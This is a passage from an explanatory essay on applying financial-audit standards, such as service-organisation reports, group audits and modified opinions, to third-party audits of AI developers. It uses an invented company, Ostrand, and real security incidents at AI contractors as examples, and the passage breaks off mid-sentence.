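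A Type 1 report can help the auditor understand the supplier, but it is not evidence that anyone carried out the controls. The auditor needs a Type 2 report or their own tests to show that. FRC's *ISA (UK) 402*, the British regulator's version, has separate requirements for using a Type 2 report as evidence and for reports that exclude a further supplier. If the excluded supplier matters to the audit, the auditor has to repeat the same steps for that supplier.

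The auditor must also be satisfied that the service auditor is competent and independent. This may be the weakest point in practice. The Journal of Accountancy reports, in a headline beside its article *Performing an attest engagement*, that accountants are worried about a push for high-volume SOC work, sold as fast and easy, at the expense of quality and objectivity. LiteLLM, the software implicated in the Mythos leak, allegedly held fake security credentials, which would be an extreme case of the same problem. An auditor should at least confirm with the accounting firm that it issued the report.

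These rules transfer to AI audits fairly well, with one large exception. ISA 402 concerns suppliers that affect a customer's accounts, and a financial auditor can often make up for a poor report by checking the figures directly. If a payroll company's report is useless, the auditor can recalculate a sample of wages from employment contracts and bank statements. An AI auditor can't check for stolen weights in a comparable way, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The AI auditor therefore has to rely much more on evidence about the supplier's controls than a financial auditor would.

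### Ostrand's cloud provider

Ostrand claims that only approved Ostrand staff can copy its weights, and its auditor is testing that claim for the calendar year 2027. Ostrand's cloud provider won't let the auditor visit but sends a Type 2 SOC 2 report with a clean opinion. Ciferi advises auditors reading such a report to judge whether it gives enough evidence on the design and operation of controls, to test the controls the customer is responsible for, and to deal with any period the report does not cover. Ostrand's auditor must also compare the report with the exact wording of the claim.

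| What the auditor checks | What the provider's report contains (all invented) | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Security and availability | An opinion on confidentiality |
| Systems | Data centres, storage and ordinary virtual machines | The new AI chip clusters, where Ostrand's model runs |
| Period | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 | The last three months of 2027 |
| Exceptions | One of 25 sampled approvals for staff access was missing | Whether the unapproved engineer could reach Ostrand's data |
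| Customer controls | Customers must manage their own accounts and encryption keys and switch on logging | Evidence that Ostrand did so |
| Carved-out companies | A contractor operates two of the data centres | The contractor's own report, or proof that Ostrand's weights were never there |

The most serious gap is in the row on systems. The report covers the stored copy of the weights, but not the copy that answers customers' questions, which runs on machines the service auditor did not examine. An auditor who looked only at the provider's name and the clean opinion would miss this.

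For the missing three months, suppliers commonly send what accountants call a bridge letter, the supplier's own unaudited statement that nothing important has changed since the report. How much weight it deserves depends on what it covers. Gomez and colleagues estimate that assurance about a model's behavior goes out of date quickly, assurance about surrounding systems such as access controls more slowly, and assurance about governance most slowly. A three-month-old finding about data-centre doors is probably still right, but one about who has access to a new chip cluster might not be.

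Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they rest on and lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. Under this proposal, the auditor's conclusion about the weights would lapse if, for example, the provider moved them to a new region or replaced its access system.

The exception in the sample needs some arithmetic. Suppose the provider granted its staff 4,000 access approvals during the year and 40 of them, or 1%, were faulty. The chance that a random sample of 25 contains none of the faulty ones is roughly

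0.99²⁵ = 0.78, or 78%

So even a report with no exceptions would be weak evidence that no approvals were faulty. Accountants accept this because a control that works 99% of the time is usually enough to keep errors in the accounts small. But Ostrand's claim is false if even one unauthorised engineer can copy the weights. The auditor would do better to ask for all the approvals, perhaps only a few dozen, that gave access to the machines holding the weights.

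Even if the provider fixed all of this and produced a second SOC 2 report with every system in scope, a full year of tests and no exceptions, the report would not support Ostrand's claim. The service auditor tests whether the provider's engineers had approval under the provider's rules. An engineer approved to maintain the chip cluster would pass that test, even if they were able to copy what is in the cluster's memory. That engineer is not on Ostrand's list of approved staff, so Ostrand's claim would be false even though the provider's controls worked.

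The remaining evidence has to be specific to Ostrand. The provider could supply its own log of staff who accessed Ostrand's machines, or hire its service auditor to run a few extra tests on Ostrand's account. Ostrand could also run its model on hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in memory, which would reduce what the provider's staff could read. Or it could change the claim to "only approved Ostrand staff and named engineers at our cloud provider", which is less impressive but can be checked.

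### Dividing duties between the developer and the cloud

The customer controls in a SOC 2 report come from the supplier and are usually generic. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is more specific and assigns controls to the different kinds of company involved in an AI service. Ostrand trains models, so it is a "model provider". The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describe what auditors should look for at such a company.

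The guidelines show where the developer's duties begin, and each duty depends on an assumption about the cloud provider. The middle column of the table comes from the guidelines, and the right-hand column lists what the cloud provider would have to do for those duties to protect the weights.

| Subject | What the auditor checks at the model provider | What the cloud provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
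| Logs | Policies cover audit logging in cloud training systems, and staff know how to use the cloud's logging tools | Keep the logs complete, and record what its own staff do |
| Keys | The developer's systems use a key management service, and the auditor reviews access logs or the rules for replacing keys | Prevent its own staff from using the keys |
| Model files | The developer signs the weights, tracks versions and validates them before release | Store the files unaltered and delete old copies when told to |
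| Outside audits | Training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure are within the scope of the audit reports | Include the same systems in its own report |

A digital signature lets Ostrand detect that someone has altered the weights, but it does not protect them from theft, because it does not stop anyone from reading them.

The last row is the most useful for a lead auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain reports such as SOC 2 Type 2 and then confirm that they cover the systems used for training and deployment. Ostrand's auditor would have caught the missing chip cluster at that step. But auditors are told to obtain these reports "if available", and when they aren't, a matrix that divides duties between companies doesn't give the auditor access to the cloud provider. The matrix also allows each company to assume that the other has covered a duty,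 which is roughly what happened between Irregular and its customers.

### Subsidiaries and the group audit

The rules for subsidiaries, which a parent can order to cooperate, assume much closer contact between the auditors. The international standard is *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)*, issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. The board last revised it in 2022, for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023, according to ICAEW's *The changing nature of group audits*.

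The lead auditor, whom the standard calls the group auditor, divides the group into components. A component can be a company, a business unit, a function or some combination of these, whichever suits the audit. This freedom is useful for AI. Ostrand's auditor could treat the team that fine-tunes models as one component even if half of it works for Ostrand AI and half for Ostrand Government.

Another firm may examine a component, in which case that firm's staff count as part of the lead auditor's team. The lead auditor tells them what to look for, supervises them and reviews their work. The lead auditor is solely responsible for the opinion and does not mention the other firm in it unless a law requires the mention.

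Using other auditors' work well is hard. Ciferi cites a 2023 inspection programme in which the French audit regulator found deficiencies in the component work of 57% of the 145 group audits it inspected. The inspections came before the revised standard took full effect, so they are evidence of the problem the revision was meant to solve but can't show whether it has worked.

#### Small errors that add up

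The standard also deals with aggregation risk, which is the chance that errors too small to matter in any one component add up to something that matters for the group. Suppose a group has ten subsidiaries, and an error of $10 million would be material in the group's accounts. If each subsidiary's auditor ignores errors below $10 million, each could leave a $3 million error, for a total of $30 million. The lead auditor therefore has to set a lower threshold for each component than for the group.

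Safety claims have no dollar total, but a version of the problem remains. Suppose Ostrand has grown to five components, each fine-tuning its own version of the model, and it claims that every version passes its safety tests. Each component's auditor finishes with a 5% chance of having missed a version that fails. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one failing version has escaped notice is

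1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%

Five audits that each look respectable support only a weak conclusion about the group. In this invented example, each auditor would need to cut their own chance of a miss to about 1% to bring the overall chance down to 5%. A claim about "every version" therefore requires more work on each component than the same auditor would do if reporting on that component alone. If all five auditors use the same flawed test, they may all miss the same fault, and running more samples of that test won't help.

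#### Dividing responsibility

In the US, AS 1206, a standard for audits of public companies, also lets the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm that audited part of the group. The lead auditor's report must then disclose the division and the size of that part, for instance as a share of the group's assets or revenue, so readers know how much of the group the lead auditor isn't responsible for.

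An AI auditor might want to divide responsibility with another auditor in a case like Ostrand Government, where some of the work could be classified and open only to auditors whose staff have security clearance. A lead auditor without cleared staff could not review the cleared firm's files, so under the international approach it would be taking responsibility for work it had never seen. Dividing the responsibility openly would be more honest.

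Readers can learn almost nothing about safety from a share of revenue, since a subsidiary with 3% of the sales may have the version of the model that refuses the fewest requests. An AI report would have to name the models, the copies of the weights and the safety claims that the other firm examined. Both firms may also leave the connection between the two parts unexamined. One could confirm that Ostrand AI sends its weights over an encrypted link, and the other that Ostrand Government stores them safely, while neither checks who can copy them on the server in between.

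The international approach is therefore the better one to adopt for most subsidiaries, because it makes one auditor responsible for the connections. Dividing responsibility makes sense where secrecy prevents a proper review, provided one of the firms agrees to examine the handover.

US auditors cannot divide responsibility in this way when they use a supplier's SOC report. The service auditor examines controls at the supplier and does not audit any part of the customer's accounts, so the user auditor stays fully responsible. The same applies to Ostrand's cloud provider, whose service auditor does not know about the claim about approved staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for AI audits where no single firm has all the expertise. Such a group would need to decide before starting whether one member answers for the whole audit or each answers for a named part.

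### ISO certificates and internal auditors

Some suppliers offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 instead of or alongside a SOC 2 report. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An outside certification body checks that the supplier's system meets the standard, then does shorter checks before the certificate expires.

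The certificate covers only the part of the organisation that the company put forward. A cloud provider's certificate might cover the AI products it sells under its own name but not how it stores Ostrand's weights. Unlike a Type 2 report, the certificate doesn't list the tests or the failures, so a lead auditor who wants to rely on it needs the certification body's full report and the company's list of the controls it chose to apply.

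Even then, the standard mostly covers whether an organisation has a sound process. This has some value for a data contractor, because the optional controls in ISO/IEC 42001 include data quality and provenance, which the security criteria in SOC 2 barely cover. An auditor could learn that the contractor records who wrote each example, but not whether a particular batch contains poisoned examples.

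Developers display certificates of both kinds on their websites. Gomez and colleagues accept that these raise confidence in particular technical claims, but they found little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide governance or whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks. More certificates of these kinds would not help, because neither kind covers those subjects.

Gomez and colleagues would use the company's internal auditors to fill part of the gap, because these auditors are there all year and can see material that a developer would hesitate to show outsiders. At Ostrand, internal auditors could check every month that logging was switched on and that departed staff had lost their accounts. These checks would cover the customer's side of the cloud provider's controls during the three months after the SOC 2 report ends.

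Internal auditors are also employees of the company under examination. Gomez and colleagues concede that in-house teams raise more doubts about independence than outsourced ones, although they expose fewer of the company's secrets. Financial auditing has a workable solution in ISA 610, which lets the outside auditor use internal auditors' work after assessing their objectivity, competence and methods. The outside auditor must repeat some of that work and keep the tasks that need the most judgement. At Ostrand, the outside auditor would accept the monthly log checks after repeating a few of them, and would decide independently whether the cloud provider's engineers make the claim about the weights false.

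Internal audit does not solve the problem of access to suppliers. Ostrand's internal auditors have no more right to enter the cloud provider's data centres than Ostrand has.

### Suppliers without a usable report

Banks and hospitals have been demanding audited reports from large cloud providers for years. Many data and evaluation contractors, however, are young companies with a handful of very large customers, and some have no comparable reports. AI companies can obtain them. Goodfire, an AI research company, says in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* that its Type 2 examination found no exceptions, and it offers a public summary, known as a SOC 3 report. But such a report may not cover what the developer's claim depends on.

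METR (2026) discloses that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March 2026, seven months after the date of METR's SOC 2 Type 1 report. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. The key was on a cloud machine that one researcher had set up personally, with an app whose login check failed and left it open to the internet. This machine was almost certainly outside the scope of the SOC 2 report, which covers METR's production platform and excludes developer sandboxes and non-production accounts.

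METR had a second near-miss in May. A fault in its public transcript viewer would have let a skilled attacker read unpublished evaluation data, some of it in METR's sensitive category, which covers output from private models and records of models' hidden reasoning. METR found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault, and it believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either incident. The clean opinion was not wrong, but it described only one platform on one day. A developer's auditor who used it as evidence that METR keeps unreleased models secret would have been applying it to the whole organisation.

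The data contractor Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach in the spring of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attackers got in through LiteLLM. They had published altered versions of the software, which were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began investigating whether its proprietary training data had been exposed.

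A good SOC 2 report on such a contractor would be relevant to that kind of breach, since it would cover how the contractor protects customers' data and installs software. It would be much less relevant to Ostrand's claim that nobody has tampered with the training data, because an expert with a valid account and a signed contract can write poisoned examples without breaking any security rule. Even under processing integrity, the closest SOC 2 category, the accountant would check whether the system handles the examples correctly, not whether the experts wrote them honestly.

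If no report fits the claim, the lead auditor must use the other routes in ISA 402. The auditor could visit Ostrand's testing contractor, inspect the test environment and rerun a sample of the biological-weapon tests with an independent biologist scoring the answers. If the contractor refuses a visit, Ostrand may have enough test records for someone else to repeat the scoring, but rescoring would not reveal a fault in how the contractor ran the tests.

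The auditor can do some useful work on the data contractor without leaving Ostrand. For example, the auditor can add poisoned examples to several incoming batches, without telling the staff who screen them, and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 45 out of 50, Ostrand's screening works reasonably well against those examples, but an attacker who knows how Ostrand screens its data would write different ones.

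## How missing evidence changes an auditor's opinion

A lead auditor can ask a supplier for its audit report, request a visit and run tests at the developer, and still lack the evidence needed to support a safety claim. If the supplier is within the scope of the audit, the auditor must decide how the missing evidence changes the opinion. Financial auditors first ask whether they have found an error or only lack evidence, and then how much of the accounts the problem could affect.

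The rules for financial auditors are in the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, usually called ISA 705. National regulators update their own editions, most recently the FRC's *ISA (UK) 705* (2025) and IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705* (revised May 2026). The Illinois law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, so some AI auditors may have to follow similar rules.

### The decision table

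The IAASB sets out the choice of opinion in a table. This version substitutes a developer's safety claim for the accounts:

| | Effect is material but not pervasive | Effect is material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence about the claim | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

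When evidence is missing, the auditor has to judge how serious any undetected errors could be, even though there may be none. If their possible effect isn't material, the opinion stays unmodified.

In a qualified opinion, an auditor who has found an error writes "except for the effects of" the matter, while one who lacks evidence writes "except for the possible effects of" it. Neither the IAASB nor the PCAOB allows the softer phrase "subject to".

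Effects on the accounts are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, if they stay within one item that could make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or if they concern disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts at all.

A single missing item can be pervasive if it is big enough, as two of the IAASB's sample reports show. In one, the auditor of a corporate group is denied access to the records, managers and auditors of a foreign company in which the group has a stake, and qualifies the opinion. In the other, the auditor is denied similar access to a joint venture that represents over 90% of the group's net assets, and disclaims an opinion.

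Auditors can lack evidence because of events outside the company's control, such as a fire or a government seizure of records, because they started work too late to watch something happen, or because the company's managers stopped them from looking. None of these is a scope limitation if another procedure provides enough evidence.

Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor can still give a clean opinion when an outcome lies in the future, provided the available evidence supports management's analysis of it. There may be a scope limitation if good evidence did exist but the auditor couldn't get it, for example because of the company's record-keeping rules. Ostrand's auditor would not qualify an opinion on 2027 just because nobody can know how customers will misuse the model in 2028, but might have to qualify it if Ostrand deleted its 2027 test logs after 30 days.

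Some AI evidence fits neither description, because nobody knows how to produce it. Ostrand's original claim that nobody has tampered with its training data would need evidence of this kind. The auditor should object to such a claim before the audit begins rather than qualify the opinion afterwards.

### When the developer blocks the auditor

ISA 705 has a special procedure for restrictions that managers impose after the auditor has accepted the job. Suppose Ostrand's managers refuse to show the auditor the records of one training run, and the auditor expects to have to qualify or disclaim as a result. The IAASB requires these steps:

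1. Ask the managers to remove the restriction.
2. If they refuse, tell the board, unless all its members also manage the company.
3. Work out whether other procedures could provide the evidence.
4. If they can't, and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, qualify the opinion.
5. If the possible effects are also pervasive, withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and legal. Otherwise, disclaim.

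Telling the board gives directors who may not have known about the refusal a chance to overrule it. This safeguard is weak at a company whose founders fill the board.

Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors that would have led to a modified opinion. Professional rules or the law may also require the auditor to report to regulators or the company's owners. An auditor who has nearly finished may instead complete as much of the audit as possible, disclaim an opinion, explain why, and then withdraw.

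Withdrawal is a poor remedy in a voluntary AI audit. Investors in a listed company expect audited accounts every year and would notice if none appeared. But the public may not know that Ostrand hired an auditor, so a quiet withdrawal would spare Ostrand any embarrassment. A published disclaimer of opinion would be more useful to readers, and before starting work, AI auditors should probably negotiate the right to issue one.

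A restriction can also weaken evidence that the auditor already has. Under ISA 705, the auditor may need to reassess the risk of fraud and consider whether to continue. If Ostrand's managers hide one training run, their statements about other runs deserve less trust. This would harm AAL-1 audits most, because that level relies most on the developer's statements.

### The US rules and the rules for non-financial subjects

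The PCAOB's standard, AS 3105, allows the same four kinds of opinion but is stricter about restrictions imposed by the client. When these significantly limit the audit, the auditor should "ordinarily" disclaim an opinion. Under ISA 705, the auditor could still give a qualified opinion if the possible effects weren't pervasive. The US approach suits AI better in this respect, because a developer that blocks an important part of the audit can't expect a mostly favorable opinion.

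US auditors must also base the exception on what the missing evidence might have changed. The PCAOB does not accept "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because that wording bases the exception on the restriction itself. A reader of an AI audit likewise wants to know which dangers the auditor could not rule out, and cares about the audit's difficulties only because of those dangers.

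A US auditor who disclaims an opinion must not list the procedures performed, since a long list could overshadow the disclaimer. The auditor must still report any other reservations about the accounts. An AI auditor who had run 300 successful tests but couldn't see who had access to the weights would likewise have good reason to leave out the tests and still report any problems found.

The closest fit for AI audits is ISAE 3000 (Revised), the standard for assurance work on subjects other than historical accounts. Its text, IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, covers such subjects as a company's compliance with a law or its statements about its own performance. It has the same kinds of modified opinion, which it calls conclusions, and practically the same definition of "pervasive". Several of its other rules are useful for AI:

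- If a client proposes terms so restrictive that the auditor expects to disclaim, the auditor must not take the job as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it.
- An auditor who lacks some evidence and has also found a material error must describe both.
- If a subject has several aspects, the auditor can give a separate conclusion on each, with a different level of assurance where appropriate.

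Under a framework that accompanies the standard, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance also may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. By analogy, if Ostrand's cloud provider refused to cooperate with an AAL-2 audit, the auditor should not relabel the work as AAL-1 and issue a clean report.

Later restrictions can also undermine a limited assurance engagement. The IAASB notes that withdrawing may be appropriate if the client imposes a further restriction after such an engagement has begun. The auditor already planned to gather less evidence, so has less to rely on when some is withheld.

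### Four opinions on Ostrand AI

In this invented example, Ostrand's auditor gives a separate conclusion, with reasonable assurance, on each of Ostrand's four claims for 2027.

#### The data contractor refuses one record

Ostrand now claims only that it screened every batch of training data for known kinds of tampering. To check that Ostrand's list of batches is complete, the auditor asks the data contractor for its delivery record. The contractor refuses because the record names the people who wrote the examples. The auditor instead compares the contractor's invoices with Ostrand's payments and receipt log. All three show 212 batches, and Ostrand has a screening result for each.

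> In our opinion, Ostrand's statement that it screened every batch of training examples it received in 2027 for known kinds of tampering is accurate in all material respects.

The opinion here is unmodified because the invoices and payments replaced the missing record, so there was no scope limitation. Under the PCAOB's rules for a similar case, the report need not mention the refusal. The invoices are better evidence than Ostrand's log alone because they came from outside the company. They would not have helped if Ostrand still claimed that nobody had tampered with the data, since an invoice doesn't show what is in a batch.

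#### The testing contractor withholds logs

The testing contractor ran ten sets of biological tests on the public model. It gave the auditor the logs for eight sets but only the scores for the other two, which cover planning laboratory work, because their logs contain questions it also uses for other customers. No auditor could show that a model will never give expert help, so the claim in this example is about the test results.

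> In our opinion, Ostrand's statement that its public model gave no expert help with a biological weapon during pre-release testing is accurate in all material respects, except for any such help that we might have found in the logs of two sets of laboratory-planning tests.

The gap is material because a regulator might act differently if the model had failed either set of tests. It is arguably not pervasive, because the auditor examined the logs for the other stages of making a weapon and found nothing wrong. A qualified opinion therefore seems right, though this is the hardest of the four to decide. If the contractor withheld all ten sets of logs and nobody could repeat the tests, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

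#### The cloud provider refuses all evidence on weight access

In this version of the example, the cloud provider doesn't even send a SOC 2 report. It won't reveal which of its staff can access the machines that hold Ostrand's weights, or let anyone check. Ostrand's logs record only what Ostrand's own staff do.

> We could not obtain evidence about who at the cloud provider can copy Ostrand's weights, so we do not express an opinion on Ostrand's statement that only approved Ostrand staff can copy them.

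The auditor should disclaim an opinion, because the possible effects of the provider's refusal are pervasive. The claim that only approved staff can copy the weights covers everyone who might copy them, and the provider's engineers may be the largest group of outsiders able to do so. If the auditor instead accepted the claim "except for the possible effects" of the refusal, the opinion would cover only Ostrand's control of its own staff, and a reader could easily mistake it for an opinion on the security of the weights.

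The steps for restrictions imposed by managers do not strictly apply here, because it was the provider that refused, not Ostrand. The auditor should still tell Ostrand's board about the refusal, since the board may be able to put more pressure on the provider than the auditor can.

#### The subsidiary skipped a test

Ostrand released a public version and a government version of its model in 2027. Ostrand's rules require a cyberattack test before any release. Release records show that Ostrand Government shipped its version in March without running the test, and two of its engineers confirm this.

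> In our opinion, Ostrand's statement that every version passed its safety tests before customers got it is inaccurate, because Ostrand Government released its March 2027 version without the required cyberattack test.

This calls for an adverse opinion, and the auditor doesn't need to show that the government version is dangerous. In one of the IAASB's sample reports, a group has broken the accounting rules by leaving a subsidiary out of its accounts. Nobody has calculated the effect, but the auditor knows that many figures would change and gives an adverse opinion. Likewise, Ostrand's auditor knows that the claim is false without knowing how the government version would have done on the test.

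The effect is pervasive because the failure concerns one of only two versions, the one that refuses fewer requests. If Ostrand had released 20 versions and skipped a minor test on one, a qualified opinion would be defensible. A disclaimer would be wrong in either case. The PCAOB does not let auditors disclaim an opinion on the grounds that they believe there are material errors, so an auditor cannot say "we could not reach a conclusion" to spare a client bad news.

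Ostrand could also correct its claim to say that every version passed except the government release of March 2027, which skipped the cyberattack test. That statement would be true. Under ISAE 3000, if the terms of the audit require a conclusion about the statement itself, the auditor can give a clean conclusion and draw readers' attention to the admitted failure.

### Adverse inferences from a refusal

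The table gives the same results whether or not a developer had a good reason to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues instead propose that auditors draw "adverse inferences" from any refusal the developer can't properly justify. They believe auditors in other fields already do this, and cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as examples.

Whether those standards support the proposal depends on what "adverse inference" means. In a court case, it usually means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. Making that assumption about Ostrand's hidden training run would lead an auditor to an adverse opinion, which neither standard allows on that basis. Under ISA 705, an auditor may give an adverse opinion only after "having obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence" that the accounts are wrong. Under AS 3105, the auditor must judge that the accounts as a whole do not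 present the company's position fairly. Under both standards, a restriction on the audit leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer.

The standards do support the weaker reading that a refusal is a reason for suspicion. ISA 705 links restrictions imposed by managers to the risk of fraud. ISAE 3000, which Brundage and colleagues don't cite in this passage, goes further. If a company refuses to provide a written statement the auditor has requested, the refusal counts as evidence, and the auditor must reconsider the integrity of the people who refused. But even under ISAE 3000, a scope limitation alone does not lead to an adverse conclusion.

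A calculation with invented numbers shows why suspicion and an adverse opinion are so far apart. Suppose that 10% of developers making a certain claim are wrong. Of those, 60% refuse to show the evidence, while 20% of developers whose claim is true also refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets. After a refusal, the chance that the claim is false is

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25, or 25%

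The refusal has raised the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 25%, which is a good reason to withhold a clean opinion. But the claim is still three times as likely to be true as false, so an adverse opinion would probably be a mistake. Starting from 10%, the claim would be more likely false than true only if developers with false claims were more than nine times as likely to refuse as developers with true ones.

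#### The case for a stricter rule

The strongest reason to go beyond the financial standards is that they can reward a developer for hiding evidence. Suppose Ostrand's records of a training run would show a serious and pervasive failure. Ostrand gets an adverse opinion if it shows the auditor the records, but a disclaimer at worst if it hides them, and under ISA 705 the auditor may withdraw without publishing anything. A listed company with a disclaimer can expect trouble from its lenders and its regulator, but it isn't yet clear that an AI developer would suffer much, especially if its customers don't know what a disclaimer is.

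An AI auditor also has fewer ways to work around a developer's refusal to share evidence, since often only the developer has the records of a training run. Readers may be unable to wait for next year's audit because some of the harms are irreversible.

These are good reasons for penalising refusals, but not for publishing findings that the auditor can't support. A developer that refused only because of a privacy law could justly complain if the auditor called its claim false. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law, trade secrets and export controls can all restrict what a developer may share, and they want a fair process for arbitrating disputes over access. The process would have to be fast, because an AAL-1 audit might last only a few weeks.

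#### When the supplier refuses

Adverse inferences are harder to justify when a supplier refuses, because the supplier's reasons may have nothing to do with the developer. If Ostrand's cloud provider turns away every customer's auditor, it would refuse whether Ostrand's claim is true or false. In the calculation above, the chance that the claim is false would stay at 10%, though the auditor would still have no evidence in the claim's favor.

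ISAE 3000 similarly separates restrictions imposed by the company under audit, or by whoever hired the auditor, from circumstances beyond their control. A refusal by an independent cloud provider would ordinarily count as beyond their control, but a refusal by Ostrand's subsidiary, Ostrand Government, would not, because Ostrand can order it to cooperate.

The developer, Ostrand, can still be partly responsible for its cloud provider's refusal. Ostrand chose the provider and may have signed a contract without asking for audit rights. It could also have encouraged the provider to refuse. The auditor should ask the provider directly, read the correspondence and find out whether other customers' auditors get the same answer. If Ostrand arranged the refusal, the auditor should treat it as a restriction that Ostrand imposed.

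A better way to make the rule stricter is to change what the developer has to show. Ostrand could claim, or a law could require, that it "can demonstrate to an auditor that only approved staff can copy the weights". If the provider refuses to cooperate and no other evidence is sufficient, Ostrand has failed to demonstrate it. The auditor can then give an adverse opinion based on evidence, without guessing what the provider is hiding or accusing Ostrand of dishonesty.

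A drawback of this approach is that some readers would wrongly conclude that the auditor had found the weights insecure. Another is that a small developer might fail because its cloud provider ignored its requests, while a larger rival with similar security got the provider's help and passed. That result is harsh, but the rival's customers would have better evidence that the weights were secure. When the developer itself refuses to provide evidence, the US rule is a sensible minimum, but the auditor should also publish what the developer refused to show and the reason it gave.

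### Judging "pervasive" when one gap could be catastrophic

Financial auditors can judge whether a gap in the evidence is pervasive by how many items it affects and how large those items are, but neither measure works well for rare disasters.

Suppose Ostrand's safety policy contains 40 requirements and the auditor gets good evidence on 39. The missing one concerns biological weapons. By number, the gap is 2.5% of the policy, and an "except for" opinion seems reasonable. Now suppose that each of the other 39 has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and would cause 10 units of harm if it did. Their expected harm (the chance of each failure multiplied by the harm it would cause, added together) is

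39 × 0.01 × 10 = 3.9 units

If the biological requirement has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing and failure would cause a million units of harm, its expected harm is 1,000 units. That is over 99% of the total, a larger share than the joint venture had in the sample report that ended in a disclaimer. But if the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is 1 unit, or about 20% of the total. The missing evidence would have helped the auditor decide which probability is closer to the truth.

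Auditors will always lack some evidence about rare disasters. If they treated every gap that involves a possible catastrophe as pervasive and issued a disclaimer, almost every frontier developer would get one, and readers could not tell careful developers from careless ones. There is some support for extra caution in the IAASB's framework, under which a wrong conclusion can have such serious consequences for readers that only reasonable assurance is meaningful.

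The disclosure part of the definition is more helpful because it depends on what readers need to understand. An auditor can adapt it by assuming the worst answer consistent with the evidence, then asking whether the rest of the opinion is still useful. If the cloud provider's engineers can all copy Ostrand's weights, an assurance about Ostrand's own staff is of little use, so a disclaimer is right. If the public model failed both sets of laboratory-planning tests, the results of the other eight sets might still be useful, which supports a qualified opinion.

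That second judgment depends on biology. If most people fail to make a weapon because they can't plan the laboratory work, a model that helps with the planning is dangerous regardless of its results on the other eight sets, and the gap is pervasive. A lead auditor without the relevant expertise would need a biologist's help to choose the kind of opinion as well as to score the tests.

Separate conclusions on each claim also help, because they let Ostrand's auditor disclaim an opinion on the weights while giving a clean opinion on the screening of training data. If the auditor instead disclaimed an opinion on Ostrand's safety as a whole, both ISA 705 and AS 3105 would ordinarily rule out a clean opinion on one part. The PCAOB reasons that such "piecemeal opinions" tend to overshadow or contradict the disclaimer. Separate conclusions carry a similar risk, because Ostrand could advertise the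 clean one and leave out the rest. The auditor can reduce this risk by insisting that Ostrand publish all four conclusions together.

Separate conclusions can also hide how claims depend on each other. The public model may refuse to help with a biological weapon only because of safeguards that a thief with the weights could remove. A reader who relies on the biological conclusion therefore needs to know that the auditor could not reach a conclusion about the security of the weights. ISA 705 addresses a related problem. In "extremely rare circumstances", an auditor who has enough evidence on each of several uncertainties must still disclaim an opinion if their combined effect makes it impossible to form one. Such combinations are probably much more common in AI, where one safeguard often works only if another does.

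## Whether an agreed exclusion should be disclosed or should qualify the opinion

Ostrand's auditor has to choose between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer when a party within the audit withholds important evidence. Ostrand could avoid both by getting the auditor to agree, before work starts, to exclude that party. The ISA 705 table does not cover this case, because an auditor who gets all the evidence needed on a smaller subject has no scope limitation. The opinion on the smaller subject can be clean, and the only sign of the exclusion may be a line in the description of scope.

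### How an accurate opinion can mislead

Suppose Ostrand and its auditor agree to exclude Ostrand Government, the subsidiary whose version of the model refuses fewer requests. The audited claim becomes "every version that Ostrand AI released passed its safety tests before customers got it". The auditor finds that the public version passed every required test and correctly gives an unmodified opinion. The same facts led to an adverse opinion when the audit included the subsidiary, because Ostrand Government had skipped a required test, so the exclusion changed the opinion without making any model safer.

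Whether the clean opinion misleads people depends on what they use it for. It gives a hospital buying the public model the information it wanted. But an insurer covering the whole group could easily think the audit covered Ostrand Government too, because most people would take "Ostrand" to include a subsidiary with Ostrand in its name. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings, both private and published, to list the assumptions under which the part examined represents the whole company. The auditor would then have to write "we assume that Ostrand Government follows the same release rules", and some readers would ask why nobody had checked.

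Leaving out the cloud provider similarly weakens the claim about the weights. A narrower claim that "no Ostrand employee outside the approved list can copy the weights" could be true even if dozens of the provider's engineers can copy them.

One remedy is to disclose the exclusion and leave the opinion unqualified. Another is to qualify the opinion, even though the auditor got all the evidence they asked for. US securities regulators have long accepted the first, but only within strict limits.

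### The US exception for newly acquired businesses

Managers of companies listed in the US must report each year on whether their internal control over financial reporting works. These controls are the checks that keep the accounts right, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. If a company buys another business in November, its managers may not have time to examine the new business's controls before the end of the year.

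Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, address this in the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007). They normally expect managers to cover every business in the group's accounts, but they do not object if managers leave out a new one on these conditions:

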